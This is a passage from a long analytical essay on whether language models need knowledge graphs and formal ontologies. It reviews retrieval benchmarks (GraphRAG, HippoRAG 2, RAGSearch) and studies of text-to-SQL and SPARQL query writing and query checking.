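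VP(WP) would put ontologies in the software around a model, for example when the model extracts facts from customer service calls that people then need to query. The essay sensibly recommends starting with a simple schema and adding axioms only for a definite need. But the second half of its title is true mainly by definition, because VP(WP) calls linked facts a "data graph" until an ontology gives them meaning, and only then a knowledge graph. Under the broader definition that Hogan and colleagues use, many knowledge graphs have no ontology.

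The case for documents is partly that they already exist. The supplier's contracts, parts lists and sales records also contain the qualifications that triples tend to lose. For the manager's question about which clinics a closure of Plant R would affect, an agent could work directly from the documents:

| The agent searches for | It finds | It learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Plant R" | The plant's contract | The plant makes Valve V |
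| "Valve V" | A parts list | Pump X contains the valve |
| "Pump X" | The sales records | Clinic A bought the pump |

Each search uses a name from the previous result, whereas dense retrieval searched only once. The agent has followed the same three links as a graph program, but nobody had to decide beforehand to store "made at" as a relation, and its searches already cover a document filed this morning. If the contract calls the part a "V-type valve", a good model may try both names, whereas a program following exact links would stop.

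The agent can also stop too early. If forty clinics bought the pump and the search tool displays ten results, it may report ten clinics. It has to repeat the work for the next manager, and it may search differently. One query to an ordinary sales database would return all forty, so this argument is most sensible when the agent has access to the company's databases as well as its documents.

Brooker (2025), who works on Amazon's cloud systems, argues for this kind of combination. Even simple tools help a model, such as counting, addition, and grep, which finds every line containing a given string. In his simplest example, a better model could do without the tool, but at about a million times the cost. He also describes an Amazon service that uses explicit rules, but a language model extracts them from documents people had already written. A solver then checks another model's answers against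 those rules.

Coding agents are probably the best evidence for plain files and search, since they can navigate large projects by searching the source code. But code is unusually well suited to search, because a function must have the same name wherever a program calls it, or the program fails. In effect, programmers maintain the stable identifiers that a graph would provide. Nothing forces a supplier's sales and purchasing departments to use one name for Valve V, and an agent that doesn't know the second name may never search for it.

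### Proofs, code and the word "neuro-symbolic"

Sceptics can now point to results such as OpenAI's solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours of the start of the project. The agents exchanged messages, read a stored copy of the internet and ran code. The account mentions no ontology or knowledge graph. This is strong evidence that difficult reasoning does not require one.

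It is weaker evidence against symbolic methods in general, because GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours formalising and verifying the proof in Lean, a proof checker. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) notes that other conjectures recently settled with AI also came with Lean proofs. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Lean was also important to the rival work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

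Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof, which is a sequence of statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". With the supplier's facts as the axioms, a very short proof would be:

```
1. Valve V is a part.
2. If Valve V is a part, then Valve V is not a clinic.
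3. Valve V is not a clinic.
```

To accept line 3, a checker only has to confirm that line 1 matches the first half of line 2 and that line 3 matches the second half. It needs no information about valves. Lean uses a richer logic, but it also checks every step mechanically.

Marcus calls such systems neuro-symbolic. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he applies the term to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, and to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, whose leaked source contained a file with 486 branch points of if-then logic. He goes further and counts any model that calls code, because running code relies on symbols and rules. He is right on a literal reading of the term. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* also makes a fair historical point when it notes that the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton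 predicted in 2020 that deep learning would "be able to do everything".

Critics reply that this makes the term too broad. In a Hacker News discussion of that essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called the argument "a surrender", because it would mean AI companies had been winning for Marcus's side since 2022. Another defended Marcus, saying that leaders of the field had dismissed the need for symbols. The first commenter has the stronger argument about the term. Nearly all software contains if-then rules, so almost any product built on a language model would qualify, and the label would no longer distinguish one design from another.

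The result provides little evidence about ontologies or knowledge graphs, whichever side is right about the word. Lean checks whether one statement follows from others, and a Python interpreter carries out instructions. Neither contains a record of who bought Pump X or a company's definition of "customer". To show that an ontology helps, researchers would have to run the same model on the same task with and without one, which the Navier–Stokes project did not do.

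Supporters of ontologies can fairly reply that most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a library in which volunteers have formally defined a large part of mathematics, and that such a library is close to being an ontology. But mathematics meets Shirky's conditions almost perfectly. Its objects have exact definitions, its users are experts, and its theorems stay true, whereas a fact such as where a product is made can change.

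The sceptics' inference from mathematics to business has a similar weakness. After OpenAI released many more results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company hadn't explained whether its system used Lean throughout or only at the end. He thought the work might be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to verify. The agents' success on Navier–Stokes shows how much they can work out from public knowledge, but no amount of reasoning from public knowledge would tell them what is inside Pump Y.

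### Does the lesson extend to a purchase record?

Sutton's examples are mostly about methods of thinking, such as how to choose a move or recognise a word, so one answer is that his lesson doesn't apply to stores of private or changing facts. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can produce its own training data by playing itself millions of times. But it can't learn from self-play that Clinic A bought a pump last Tuesday. Somebody has to record the sale, and the agent has to read the record. The record also isn't built into the agent, so the supplier can keep it when it replaces the model.

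Sutton's remarks in the interview suggest the opposite answer. He said that the world is too large for anyone to teach in advance, so a worker becomes useful by encountering a particular part of it. An agent should therefore learn on the job, and what it learns would go "into the weights". After a year at the supplier, it would remember the customers much as an experienced clerk does. But Sutton also said that training today's networks on something new often damages what they learned before, so they may not be able to do this. Even if researchers solve that problem, experienced clerks still look things up, and an auditor will want to see the order itself.

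A more modest version of the second answer is harder to dismiss. The facts have to be stored somewhere, but an ontology also contains people's ideas about how those facts fit together, and those ideas are much more like the chess knowledge that search made obsolete. If a model can work out from the parts list that Valve V is a part, the supplier may not need an axiom to derive it. On this view, the lesson applies far more to ontologies than to databases. A graph of plain facts falls in between, because the facts still have to be stored but an agent may be able to find the links itself.

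Some definitions are decisions, however, and a model cannot learn a decision that nobody has made. Shirky's example was that an SUV counts as a light truck in America because the government says so. Similarly, a model can learn how people generally use the word "clinic", but the supplier or its regulator has to decide whether it includes a vet's practice in a safety recall. They could write that decision as an axiom or as a sentence in a policy document.

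Sutton's lesson is also about the long run. He wrote that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". In 2025 he called the lesson an observation about one period of history and said it need not hold for the next seventy years. A company choosing software for the next three years may reasonably care more about the short term, provided the ontology pays for itself before a better model makes it redundant.

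## Does a graph find better evidence than text search?

To test whether a model needs somebody to record the links between facts, researchers give it a graph in one run and plain search (here, dense retrieval of passages) in another, then compare the answers. Published results range from a 27-point lead for graphs to a clear win for plain search. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

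### Questions about a whole collection

In 2024 Edge and colleagues reported that Microsoft's GraphRAG beat plain search on questions about an entire collection of documents. These questions have no answer key, so a language model read two answers side by side and chose the more comprehensive or more diverse one. Developers of later graph systems adopted this way of comparing answers.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested the judge. They ran one graph system, LightRAG, twice on the same questions and had GPT-4o-mini compare the two sets of answers. The result should have been close to even, but one set, whose answers were longer and came first in the prompt, won 90% of the time. Four other models made the same mistake. The order of the answers alone could produce a gap of more than 30 points, and adding 25 tokens (word fragments) to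 an answer of about 200 could produce a gap of more than 50.

They then repeated the comparison with plain search under fairer conditions. The judge saw each pair in both orders, could declare a tie, and compared answers of similar length. LightRAG's developers had reported that it won on 66.7% of questions about a collection of agriculture textbooks. Under the fairer conditions it won on 39.1%, and plain search won more often. The best graph system, FastGraphRAG, led plain search by less than ten points, and Microsoft's GraphRAG came between the two. The graph systems generally did better against plain search as the collections grew.

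The questions in earlier tests were often poor too, because a model had written them from only the beginning and end of each document. One question about a Harry Potter novel was how to predict box office success. Zeng and colleagues generated questions from a knowledge graph of the text and the original passages. Readers found these questions much easier to answer from the book, but the method may have favoured systems that search a graph.

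*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared systems' answers with human-written summaries. On all four sets of summaries, answers from Microsoft's whole-collection mode shared less wording with the human versions than plain search's answers did. However, most of the questions were about particular people or events, and Edge and colleagues had designed that mode for broader questions. A model used as judge preferred plain search for comprehensiveness and Microsoft's system for diversity. The order of the answers still affected GPT-5.4's judgments, though less than GPT-4o's. Cluster summaries therefore seem to give broader but less detailed answers, a more modest benefit than the early win rates suggested.

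People may value that breadth. In *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue (2026) asked three graph systems 32 questions about four related design meetings. A human rater gave Microsoft's GraphRAG an average of 1.03 points out of 2, and the other two 0.66 and 0.59. GraphRAG's largest lead was on questions that required collecting items from several meetings. But its answers averaged 265 words, compared with nine for HippoRAG, which often returned almost nothing. The test did not include plain search.

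### One fact or several

Questions with known answers are easier to score. Han and colleagues gave every system the same document chunks, embedding model and answering model (Llama 3.1 8B). The table shows three of the systems. Microsoft's local mode starts from the entities in the question and looks at their neighbours and the smaller clusters around them.

| Questions | Plain search | Microsoft's GraphRAG, local mode | HippoRAG 2 |
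|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, mostly one fact | 64.8 | 63.0 | 61.0 |
| HotpotQA, two or more facts | 60.0 | 61.7 | 63.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG, all questions | 67.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| MultiHop-RAG, order or timing of events | 30.7 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| MultiHop-RAG, no answer in the documents | 96.0 | 80.1 | 85.7 |

The first two rows are F1 scores, which reward the right words in an answer and penalise extra ones, and the rest are percentages of correct answers. Plain search does best when one passage contains the answer. The graph systems lead by about two or three points overall on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts stated separately, and by about 20 on questions about time. They do worse when the documents don't contain the answer and the system should say so. Microsoft's whole-collection mode identified only 19.3% of these questions as unanswerable. A graph can apparently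 supply enough related material to make a wrong answer look supported, which is a serious fault in a system adopted to reduce hallucination.

Results also depend heavily on how well software extracted the graph. A version that gave the model only triples scored 25.0 on HotpotQA, less than half the score of plain search, partly because about a third of the correct answers were missing from its graph. In another test, Han and colleagues changed only the model that extracted Microsoft's graph. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama writing the answers, accuracy on MultiHop-RAG was 65.8% without a graph, 71.2% with a graph extracted by GPT-4o-mini and 75.1% with one extracted by GPT-4o. On unanswerable questions, however, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.1% with the better graph.

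The two kinds of search also succeed on different questions. On 13.6% of MultiHop-RAG questions, Microsoft's local mode was right and plain search was wrong, while on 11.6% the reverse was true. When the larger Llama was given the material from both, it did 6.4% better than with the better method alone.

Graphs do less well on GraphRAG-Bench, a benchmark designed to show when they are useful. Liu and Wei report results for its 2,062 medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing and marking the answers. Plain search with five passages scored 61.7%, while the best of the eight conventional graph systems, HippoRAG 2, scored 60.8%.

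Their retrieval scores suggest why a graph can find more evidence without producing better answers. For questions requiring complex reasoning, the material retrieved by RAPTOR, which organises passages into a tree of summaries, supported 89.7% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 85.0% for plain search. But RAPTOR's material scored only 53.2 for relevance, against 84.1 for plain search, because it included much more that the model didn't need. Plain search did worse on creative tasks that draw on many passages, where it found 44.9% of the evidence and the conventional graph systems found between 60% and 84%.

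### Letting the model search again

All these tests retrieved material in a fixed way before the model answered. Sceptics expect a graph to become unnecessary once the model can search repeatedly (agentic search). *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RAGSearch to test this. It compares plain search with five graph methods on three sets of general questions and three sets of multi-hop questions. The graph methods are Microsoft's GraphRAG, RAPTOR, HippoRAG 2, HyperGraphRAG and LinearRAG.

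The main tests used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name or phrase. With a single retrieval, the best graph method led plain search by an average of 27.2 points on multi-hop questions but only 0.5 on general ones.

Fan and colleagues then added agents. In Search-o1, the model decides when to search and condenses what it finds. GraphSearch divides the question into smaller ones and checks the evidence for gaps. The third arrangement trains the model to search by reinforcement learning. Averaging the three multi-hop sets gives:

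| Way of searching | Plain search | Best graph method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 25.2 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| Trained agents | 27.9 | 53.5 | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that agentic search narrows the gap between plain search and graph methods, but that graphs remain better for multi-hop reasoning. The evidence for narrowing is weak. The reported gap falls from 27.2 to 26.6 points with the two untrained agents, but the 26.6 averages a smaller gap under Search-o1 and a larger one under GraphSearch. Search-o1 hardly improved plain search and made the graph methods worse. GraphSearch improved both, but helped the graph methods more.

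A bigger problem with the gap is that the two sides searched different collections. Plain search used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graphs covered only the passages that came with the test questions. Those passages include the evidence for the answers, and there are far fewer of them to search through. An unknown part of the 27-point gap therefore comes from searching an easier collection. The table also compares one plain system with whichever of five graph methods did best on each question set, which favours the graphs a little more.

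The size of the graphs' lead also depends on how answers are scored. Suppose the correct answer is "Rotterdam" and the model writes "Valve V is made in Rotterdam". This gets full marks if a response only has to contain the correct answer, but its F1 score is 0.29. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers, here 2 × 1/(6 + 1). When single retrieval is scored by F1, the graphs' lead falls from 27.7 points to 13.6 on HotpotQA, and from 27.0 to 12.1 on MuSiQue, another multi-hop set. On the two general sets for which Fan and colleagues report F1, plain search leads by more than 11 points. Han and colleagues, who used the same collection for both methods, found that HippoRAG 2 led by three F1 points on HotpotQA.

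Their own retrieval figures are also hard to reconcile with graphs being much better at finding evidence. With Search-o1 on HotpotQA, plain search had a recall of 79.4% and HippoRAG 2 had 80.3%, yet the share of correct answers differed by nearly nine points. The graph versions did give steadier results across repeated runs.

Fan and colleagues also report that graphs help larger models less. Among models trained to search, graphs' average lead over plain search fell from 14.70 points at 3 billion parameters to 9.75 at 7 billion. But this average covers four question sets, and more than half of the fall came from Natural Questions, where a 7.2-point lead for graphs became a 4.2-point lead for plain search. On the two multi-hop sets, graphs' average lead fell only from 22.9 to 20.1 points. With Search-o1, which was not trained to search, going from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters shrank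 the gap on HotpotQA and widened it on MuSiQue. Even the largest of these models is far weaker than the ones companies now use as agents, so RAGSearch provides little evidence about whether a current model could follow the links itself.

### Plain search with a stronger model

Tuora, Galiński and colleagues (2026), who work at Samsung, tested their own system, UnWeaver, in *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG*. They used a larger answering model, GPT-OSS-120B, and a newer embedding model. Before any questions arrive, a language model lists and describes the entities in each chunk. UnWeaver then finds the entities whose descriptions are closest to a question, and each of these counts as a vote for the chunks that mention it. UnWeaver records which chunks mention an entity but doesn't link entities to each other.

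GPT-OSS-120B broke every answer into separate claims and compared them with the claims in the reference answer. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match:

| Material given to the model | COVID-QA | eManual | Tech-QA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.205 | 0.148 |
| From Microsoft's GraphRAG | 0.309 | 0.342 | 0.285 | 0.135 |
| From plain search | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.322 | 0.201 |
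| From HippoRAG 2 | 0.374 | 0.468 | 0.345 | 0.220 |
| From UnWeaver | 0.382 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 0.203 |
| The correct passages | 0.477 | 0.532 | 0.337 | 0.218 |

Plain search always scores close to the best system, and Microsoft's GraphRAG always scores worst. On MuSiQue, the model did better with no documents than with the material GraphRAG supplied. The test did not suit GraphRAG, because three of the four question sets are about single facts and the prompt called for one-sentence answers. The scoring is also crude. HippoRAG 2 scored higher than the correct passages on two sets, which should hardly be possible if the score measured the quality of the evidence. The same model wrote and marked the answers, and differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

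A smaller test at Health Canada had a similar result. Ghanadian, Kamali and Tekieh (2026), in *Enhancing Scientific Literature Chatbots with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how well answers about pesticide research stuck to the retrieved material. Plain search over a collection of papers scored 0.830, a graph scored 0.761, and a combination of the two scored 0.834. They write that the graph gave more logically coherent answers, but neither of their measures tests coherence.

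Three of these studies tested HippoRAG 2 on MuSiQue, and comparing its lead over text search in each shows roughly how much the set-up matters. Fan and colleagues used Search-o1 with a 7-billion-parameter model, gave graph and text search different collections, and found a lead of 19.8 points. Liu and Wei used GPT-4o-mini with a single retrieval and found a lead of 4.9 points on the same kind of score. Tuora and colleagues found the equivalent of 1.9 points out of 100. The lead shrinks as the answering model gets stronger, but the collections and scoring also changed, so these results can't establish the cause.

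### Do the relations need names?

UnWeaver's results suggest that an index of entities can be about as useful as a full graph. When Tuora and colleagues replaced the vote with personalised PageRank, as in HippoRAG 2, the results were slightly worse on all four sets.

Liu and Wei provide stronger support for graphs without labelled relations. LinearRAG, which extracts no relations, scored 65.3% on the medical questions, above plain search and all the conventional graph systems. NexusRAG, their extension of it, scored 73.9%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where answering usually means connecting two Wikipedia pages, plain search scored 43.0%, compared with 55.0% for HippoRAG 2, 65.0% for LinearRAG and 68.7% for NexusRAG. The links between passages were clearly useful there, even though the software had not recorded what they meant.

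The size of NexusRAG's lead over LinearRAG depends on which model marks the answers. When Liu and Wei had three models mark the same medical answers, the lead was 8.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, 5.0 with Qwen3.6 and 2.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In RAGSearch, however, HippoRAG 2, which does extract relations, beat LinearRAG on all three multi-hop sets under both untrained agents. The graph methods in that benchmark all worked from the passages supplied with the questions, so the unequal collections don't affect this comparison. But the two systems also differ in how they search, and neither study varied only the relations. The results suggest that systems without named relations compete well with those that have them, but they don't show that the names are useless.

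### Supplied graphs and extracted graphs

A graph that software extracts from documents can't contain any true fact that the documents lack. It can only make existing facts easier to find, and it adds errors. A graph that experts have built separately may contain facts that the text doesn't mention. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, compared the two kinds on a medical collection with descriptions of about 129,000 genes, drugs, diseases and other entities. The supplied graph has 8.1 million relations among them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions that people had written, such as which gene has a certain function, location and role in the body. The score is the share of questions for which its first choice was correct:

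| What the model could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 0.61 |
| Descriptions and a graph extracted from them | 0.56 |
| Descriptions and the supplied graph | 0.64 |
| Supplied graph only | 0.14 |
| Descriptions with each entity's direct relations added as text | 0.70 |
| Agent searching the descriptions | 0.69 |
| Agent searching the descriptions and the supplied graph | 0.61 |

The extracted graph made the answers worse and the supplied one made them slightly better, which fits the idea that a graph helps when it adds new information. The best result came from copying each entity's relations from the supplied graph into that entity's description and using plain search. At the medical supplier, this would mean adding "contains Valve V" to the page on Pump X. The model still uses what people put into the graph, but it doesn't need to search the graph when it answers. The method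 covers only direct links, so the page on Clinic A would mention Pump X but not Plant R.

The agent did worse with the graph than without it. Chen and colleagues found that such agents filled their prompts with repeated material. After they removed the duplicates and let the graph tool return more paths, the agent with the graph scored 0.64, still below the original agent with only the descriptions. Judging by the scores, there were about 109 questions, so the supplied graph gained three questions over the descriptions alone, which could be chance, while adding the relations as text gained nine.

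### Graphs as memory for agents

Han and colleagues also compared the two kinds of search as memory for agents, using LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Plain search scored 0.511 overall, and HippoRAG 2, which searches a graph, scored 0.525. The graph's largest gain was on questions that drew on several sessions, where it scored 0.361 against 0.336 for plain search. It did slightly worse on open-domain questions. The comparison was controlled and the graph helped most on the type of question where it was expected to, but the gain was small. The plain search was also ordinary dense retrieval, and an agent that kept notes in plain files and searched them repeatedly might do better.

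Other results are similarly mixed. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* describes an experiment in which either graph or flat memory could do better, depending on what the memory returned to the model. It also reports that the graph version of Mem0, a memory system for agents, improved results on some categories of LoCoMo questions and worsened them on others. *Memanto* (2026) puts the graph's overall benefit in Mem0's own tests at about 2%, and argues that a model can usually do without the graph if it receives more of the relevant original text. The paper presents a memory system without a graph, so its authors had an interest in that conclusion.

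Most of these tests use a fixed record, whereas a working agent's facts keep changing. According to *Learning to Remember* (2026), the important question is whether graph memory is more reliable than simpler text retrieval as facts are updated. One wrong link can mislead an agent in several later tasks, and software that fills in missing links can turn guesses into lasting "facts". But attaching dates to facts, as Zep does, might help a model ignore outdated ones.

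### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would use a collection of real records for which experts have also built a graph. One current model would answer the same questions several times, with the same limits on searches and text, using:

1. text search alone, by keyword and by embedding;
2. text search with an index of entities but no named relations;
3. a graph extracted from the records;
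4. the experts' graph alongside the records;
5. the records with the experts' facts added as ordinary sentences.

Comparing the last two would separate the value of the experts' knowledge from the value of storing it as a graph. Comparing the second and third would show whether named relations help. The questions should come from people who need the answers. Some should require a single fact, some a long chain of facts and some a complete list, and some should have no recorded answer. Some facts should change during the test. People would mark the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and check separately whether each system had retrieved the necessary evidence.

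If text search matched the experts' graph at following chains of facts and finding complete lists, there would be little reason to build a graph for finding evidence. If text search matched the graph only after someone added the experts' facts to the text, organisations would still need to pay for that knowledge, but they could store it in their documents.

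## Do formal ontologies help models write and check queries?

Companies keep much of their information in databases rather than text, so a language model has to write a correct query to find out, for example, which clinics bought Pump X. An ontology might help because the model can read it before writing the query, and software can check the finished query against its axioms. But the ontology also gives the relation "bought" a readable name and perhaps a sentence of description, both of which a well-labelled database table could supply. When an ontology improves a model's score, the cause may therefore be the axioms, the words or something else that came with them.

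### The insurance benchmark

The best-known evidence comes from Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*. They took 13 tables from a standard database design for insurers and wrote 43 questions, ranging from lists of claims to loss ratios. In one condition, GPT-4 received the table definitions and wrote a query in SQL. In the other, it received an OWL ontology and wrote SPARQL, which software translated into SQL for the same database. GPT-4 was right 16.7% of the time with SQL and 54.2% with the ontology:

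| Type of question | SQL | SPARQL |
|---|---|---|
| Simple list, up to four tables | 26% | 71% |
| Calculation, up to four tables | 37% | 67% |
| Simple list, five or more tables | 0% | 36% |
| Calculation, five or more tables | 0% | 39% |

Both queries ran on the same data, but the two prompts contained different information, so the knowledge graph may not explain the whole gap. The tables use codes to distinguish the agent who sold a policy from the person who holds it, and the table definitions don't list the codes. Some definitions also refer to tables that were not in the prompt. The ontology has a separate relation for "sold by agent", so GPT-4 didn't need the code. People had also written a mapping from each relation to the right tables, which left the model with less to work out. When GPT-4 wrote SQL, it invented column names, values and links between tables. With the ontology, it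 typically followed a relation backwards or skipped a step in a chain when it made a mistake.

Sequeda and colleagues concede that one could call the result predictable, since the graph "contains all the required context", and say they wanted to measure the size of the effect. They did not test SQL with the same context, such as a description of each column. All three worked for data.world, which sells data catalogues built on knowledge graphs, and their paper advises companies to invest in one. Their simple ontology left out class hierarchies and limits on how many values a relation may have, which they list as later additions, so the result doesn't show whether richer axioms help.

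Allemang and Sequeda then introduced the Ontology-based Query Check, which rejects queries that break the ontology's domain and range axioms and asks the model to repair them. In this ontology, a claim is made against a "policy coverage detail", which belongs to a policy. Models tend to link the claim directly to the policy, as people would in conversation, and the check rejects the query because that link breaks the range axiom. With the check and up to three repairs, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 72.6%. The system returned "unknown" another 8% of the time and was wrong about 20% of the time.

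That is a large improvement, but it can't all be attributed to the axioms. In about 30% of cases where a rule fired, it concerned the columns of the result, such as requiring a readable claim number instead of an internal identifier. The model also got several attempts at a rejected query, whereas it had only one in the earlier test. Allemang and Sequeda report no comparison with simply telling the model to check its work.

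### The same questions in 2026

Newer models do far better when given only the table definitions. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna this way on 38 of the insurance questions, three times each. The model's SQL was right in 78 of 114 runs, or 68%. That is higher than GPT-4's score with the ontology in 2023, though the 2026 scoring was more lenient because it accepted answers with extra columns. Counting those answers as wrong gives 61%.

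Ai also reports a 2026 re-run by dbt, a company that sells a semantic layer. On 11 of the questions, direct SQL scored 64.5% and dbt's semantic layer scored 72.7%. The semantic layer answered the questions its builders had prepared it for and failed on the rest.

Ai's own system did much better, with 113 correct runs out of 114 and one refusal. The model in this system never writes SQL. It chooses from a list of concepts, measures and routes between them, and ordinary software builds the query. The software uses a semantic model in which Ai recorded that "AG" means an agent and "PH" a policy holder. It also prevents a common kind of double counting. Suppose a policy has two premium payments, of $100 and $200, and three losses. A query that links the policy to both tables produces 2 × 3 = 6 rows, so each payment appears three times and the total premium comes to $900 instead of $300. Ai's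 software adds up the premiums and the losses separately before combining them. Direct SQL gave a wrong answer in 29 runs, each time without an error message.

This is good evidence for writing down what the data means and letting software apply it, but weaker evidence for a formal ontology, since Ai says the method doesn't depend on any particular ontology language. The method needs a record of the relations, the roles and which links can multiply rows. The direct SQL condition again lacked that record, and Ai developed the system while looking at the benchmark's questions. Ai also excluded six questions after seeing the systems' outputs. With all 44 included, the system answered 38 correctly in every run, compared with 22 for direct SQL.

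### One ontology in eight forms

A study of brain-scan records comes closer to separating the words from the structure. In *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, Fitch and Kurtz (2026) built a graph for the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics that describes 2,000 MRI experiments from 80 studies in about ten million triples. Because the scans are of human subjects, privacy rules required the institute to run the models on its own machines. Fitch and Kurtz tested eight variants of the open model Qwen3, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, on 21 questions. One question was which experiments in a certain study took place before June 2025 and had a subject older than 42.

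They gave the models the same ontology in eight forms, with three versions of the instructions and four settings for randomness, which made more than 16,000 runs. The table shows the best score that any combination achieved with each form:

| What the model received | Correct answers out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Full ontology | 21 (100%) |
| Ontology without labels and descriptions | 17 (81%) |
| One line per property, with data types | 15 (71%) |
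| One line per property, grouped by class | 14 (67%) |
| One line per property | 13 (62%) |
| Plain list of triples | 10 (48%) |
| Generic names, as a dictionary | 4 (19%) |
| Generic names, as a graph | 1 (5%) |

(The text of the paper gives 10% for the last row.)

Removing the labels and descriptions lowered the score by four questions, or 19 percentage points. The description of "handedness", for example, lists the possible values, so a model can search for "Left" instead of "L". Reducing the ontology to one line per property lowered the score by another four questions, so the formal declarations seem to have helped too. Replacing the readable names with generic ones lowered it by at least nine more.

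Even with the full ontology, the models received the declarations as text, and no reasoner applied them when a query ran. However, the software that built the graph had already applied one kind of axiom. The ontology states that "study has experiment" and "is experiment of study" are the same relation in opposite directions, so the software stored every such link both ways. A query therefore works in whichever direction the model writes the relation, which avoids one of GPT-4's typical mistakes with the insurance ontology.

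Orzechowski and colleagues also found that models do worse without meaningful names. When they replaced the names in Rhea, a public database of biochemical reactions, with meaningless identifiers, Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy fell from 96% to 68%, and that of Qwen3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, fell from 92% to 30%. Some of this drop probably occurred because the models could no longer use what they remembered about Rhea from training. Without access to the database, Sonnet wrote correct queries for 46% of the questions about the original Rhea, but for only 1% of those about the renamed copy. A company's private ontology can have clear names, but a model won't have seen them in training.

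Fitch and Kurtz also automatically converted their graph into an SQL database, keeping the readable names and turning the descriptions into column comments. The best score with SQL was 12 out of 21 (57%), compared with 100% with SPARQL. Without the comments, it fell to nine. They attribute the gap between SPARQL and SQL to structure that OWL makes explicit and table definitions partly lose, such as the two directions of a relation.

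The comparison gave SPARQL several advantages. Fitch and Kurtz developed the ontology, instructions and test questions together. They changed names that confused a model, added instructions when a model kept making the same mistake, and turned users' questions that the system handled badly into new tests. Staff could also save a successful query from the web interface as a test case, with its result as the correct answer. The SQL database was not tuned this way. Two of the 21 questions, which ask for every property of a dataset or for the contents of the ontology itself, also suit a graph better than tables. SQL failed both, and without them it would score 12 out of 19, or 63%. Despite SPARQL's advantages, the two smallest models did better with SQL. Fitch and Kurtz acknowledge that a database designed by hand for these questions would probably narrow the gap, and that accuracy on new questions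 may be lower.

The 100% result shows that a modest local model can become very reliable on familiar questions if people keep refining the vocabulary it is given. It is unclear how much of that requires OWL.

### How often a check is right

A finished query can also be tested against the axioms. Orzechowski and colleagues did the most careful study of such checks. They had seven models answer 210 questions about UniProt, a public protein database, three times each. Software generated the questions along with correct queries. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that could be checked, and 15.5% of those queries were wrong.

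They built checks from several ontologies. UniProt's own experts had written one. Software derived another from the data, by recording which classes and relations occur together at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote others from a summary of the data. For comparison, they also tried the printed rules of the Ontology-based Query Check, a language model acting as judge, and the simple rule of flagging any query that returns nothing:

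| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniProt's published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Query Check, first six rules | 34.8% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |
| Query returned nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |

The last column depends on how many answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, about 155 would be wrong and 845 right. The check based on the published ontology would flag 29 of the wrong answers and 142 of the right ones, so 29 of its 171 flags (17%) would be correct. Random flags would be correct 15.5% of the time, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

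Orzechowski and colleagues then separated the published ontology's rules by type. Flags from domain and range axioms were no better than random. Flags for using the wrong class, or a term the ontology doesn't declare, were about eight percentage points better than random. The ontology's seven disjointness axioms flagged no additional answers, because every answer that broke one also broke another rule. This is the most direct evidence on whether formal axioms make good checks, and it is discouraging for domain and range axioms and disjointness axioms, the two kinds that such checks rely on most.

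Real mistakes were also much harder to catch than artificial ones. When Orzechowski and colleagues inserted faults into correct queries, most of the faulty queries returned nothing, so the simplest rule in the table caught 79% of the faults that changed the answer. But almost all of the models' own wrong queries returned something plausible. A developer who tests a checker only on artificial faults will therefore greatly overestimate how many real mistakes it catches.

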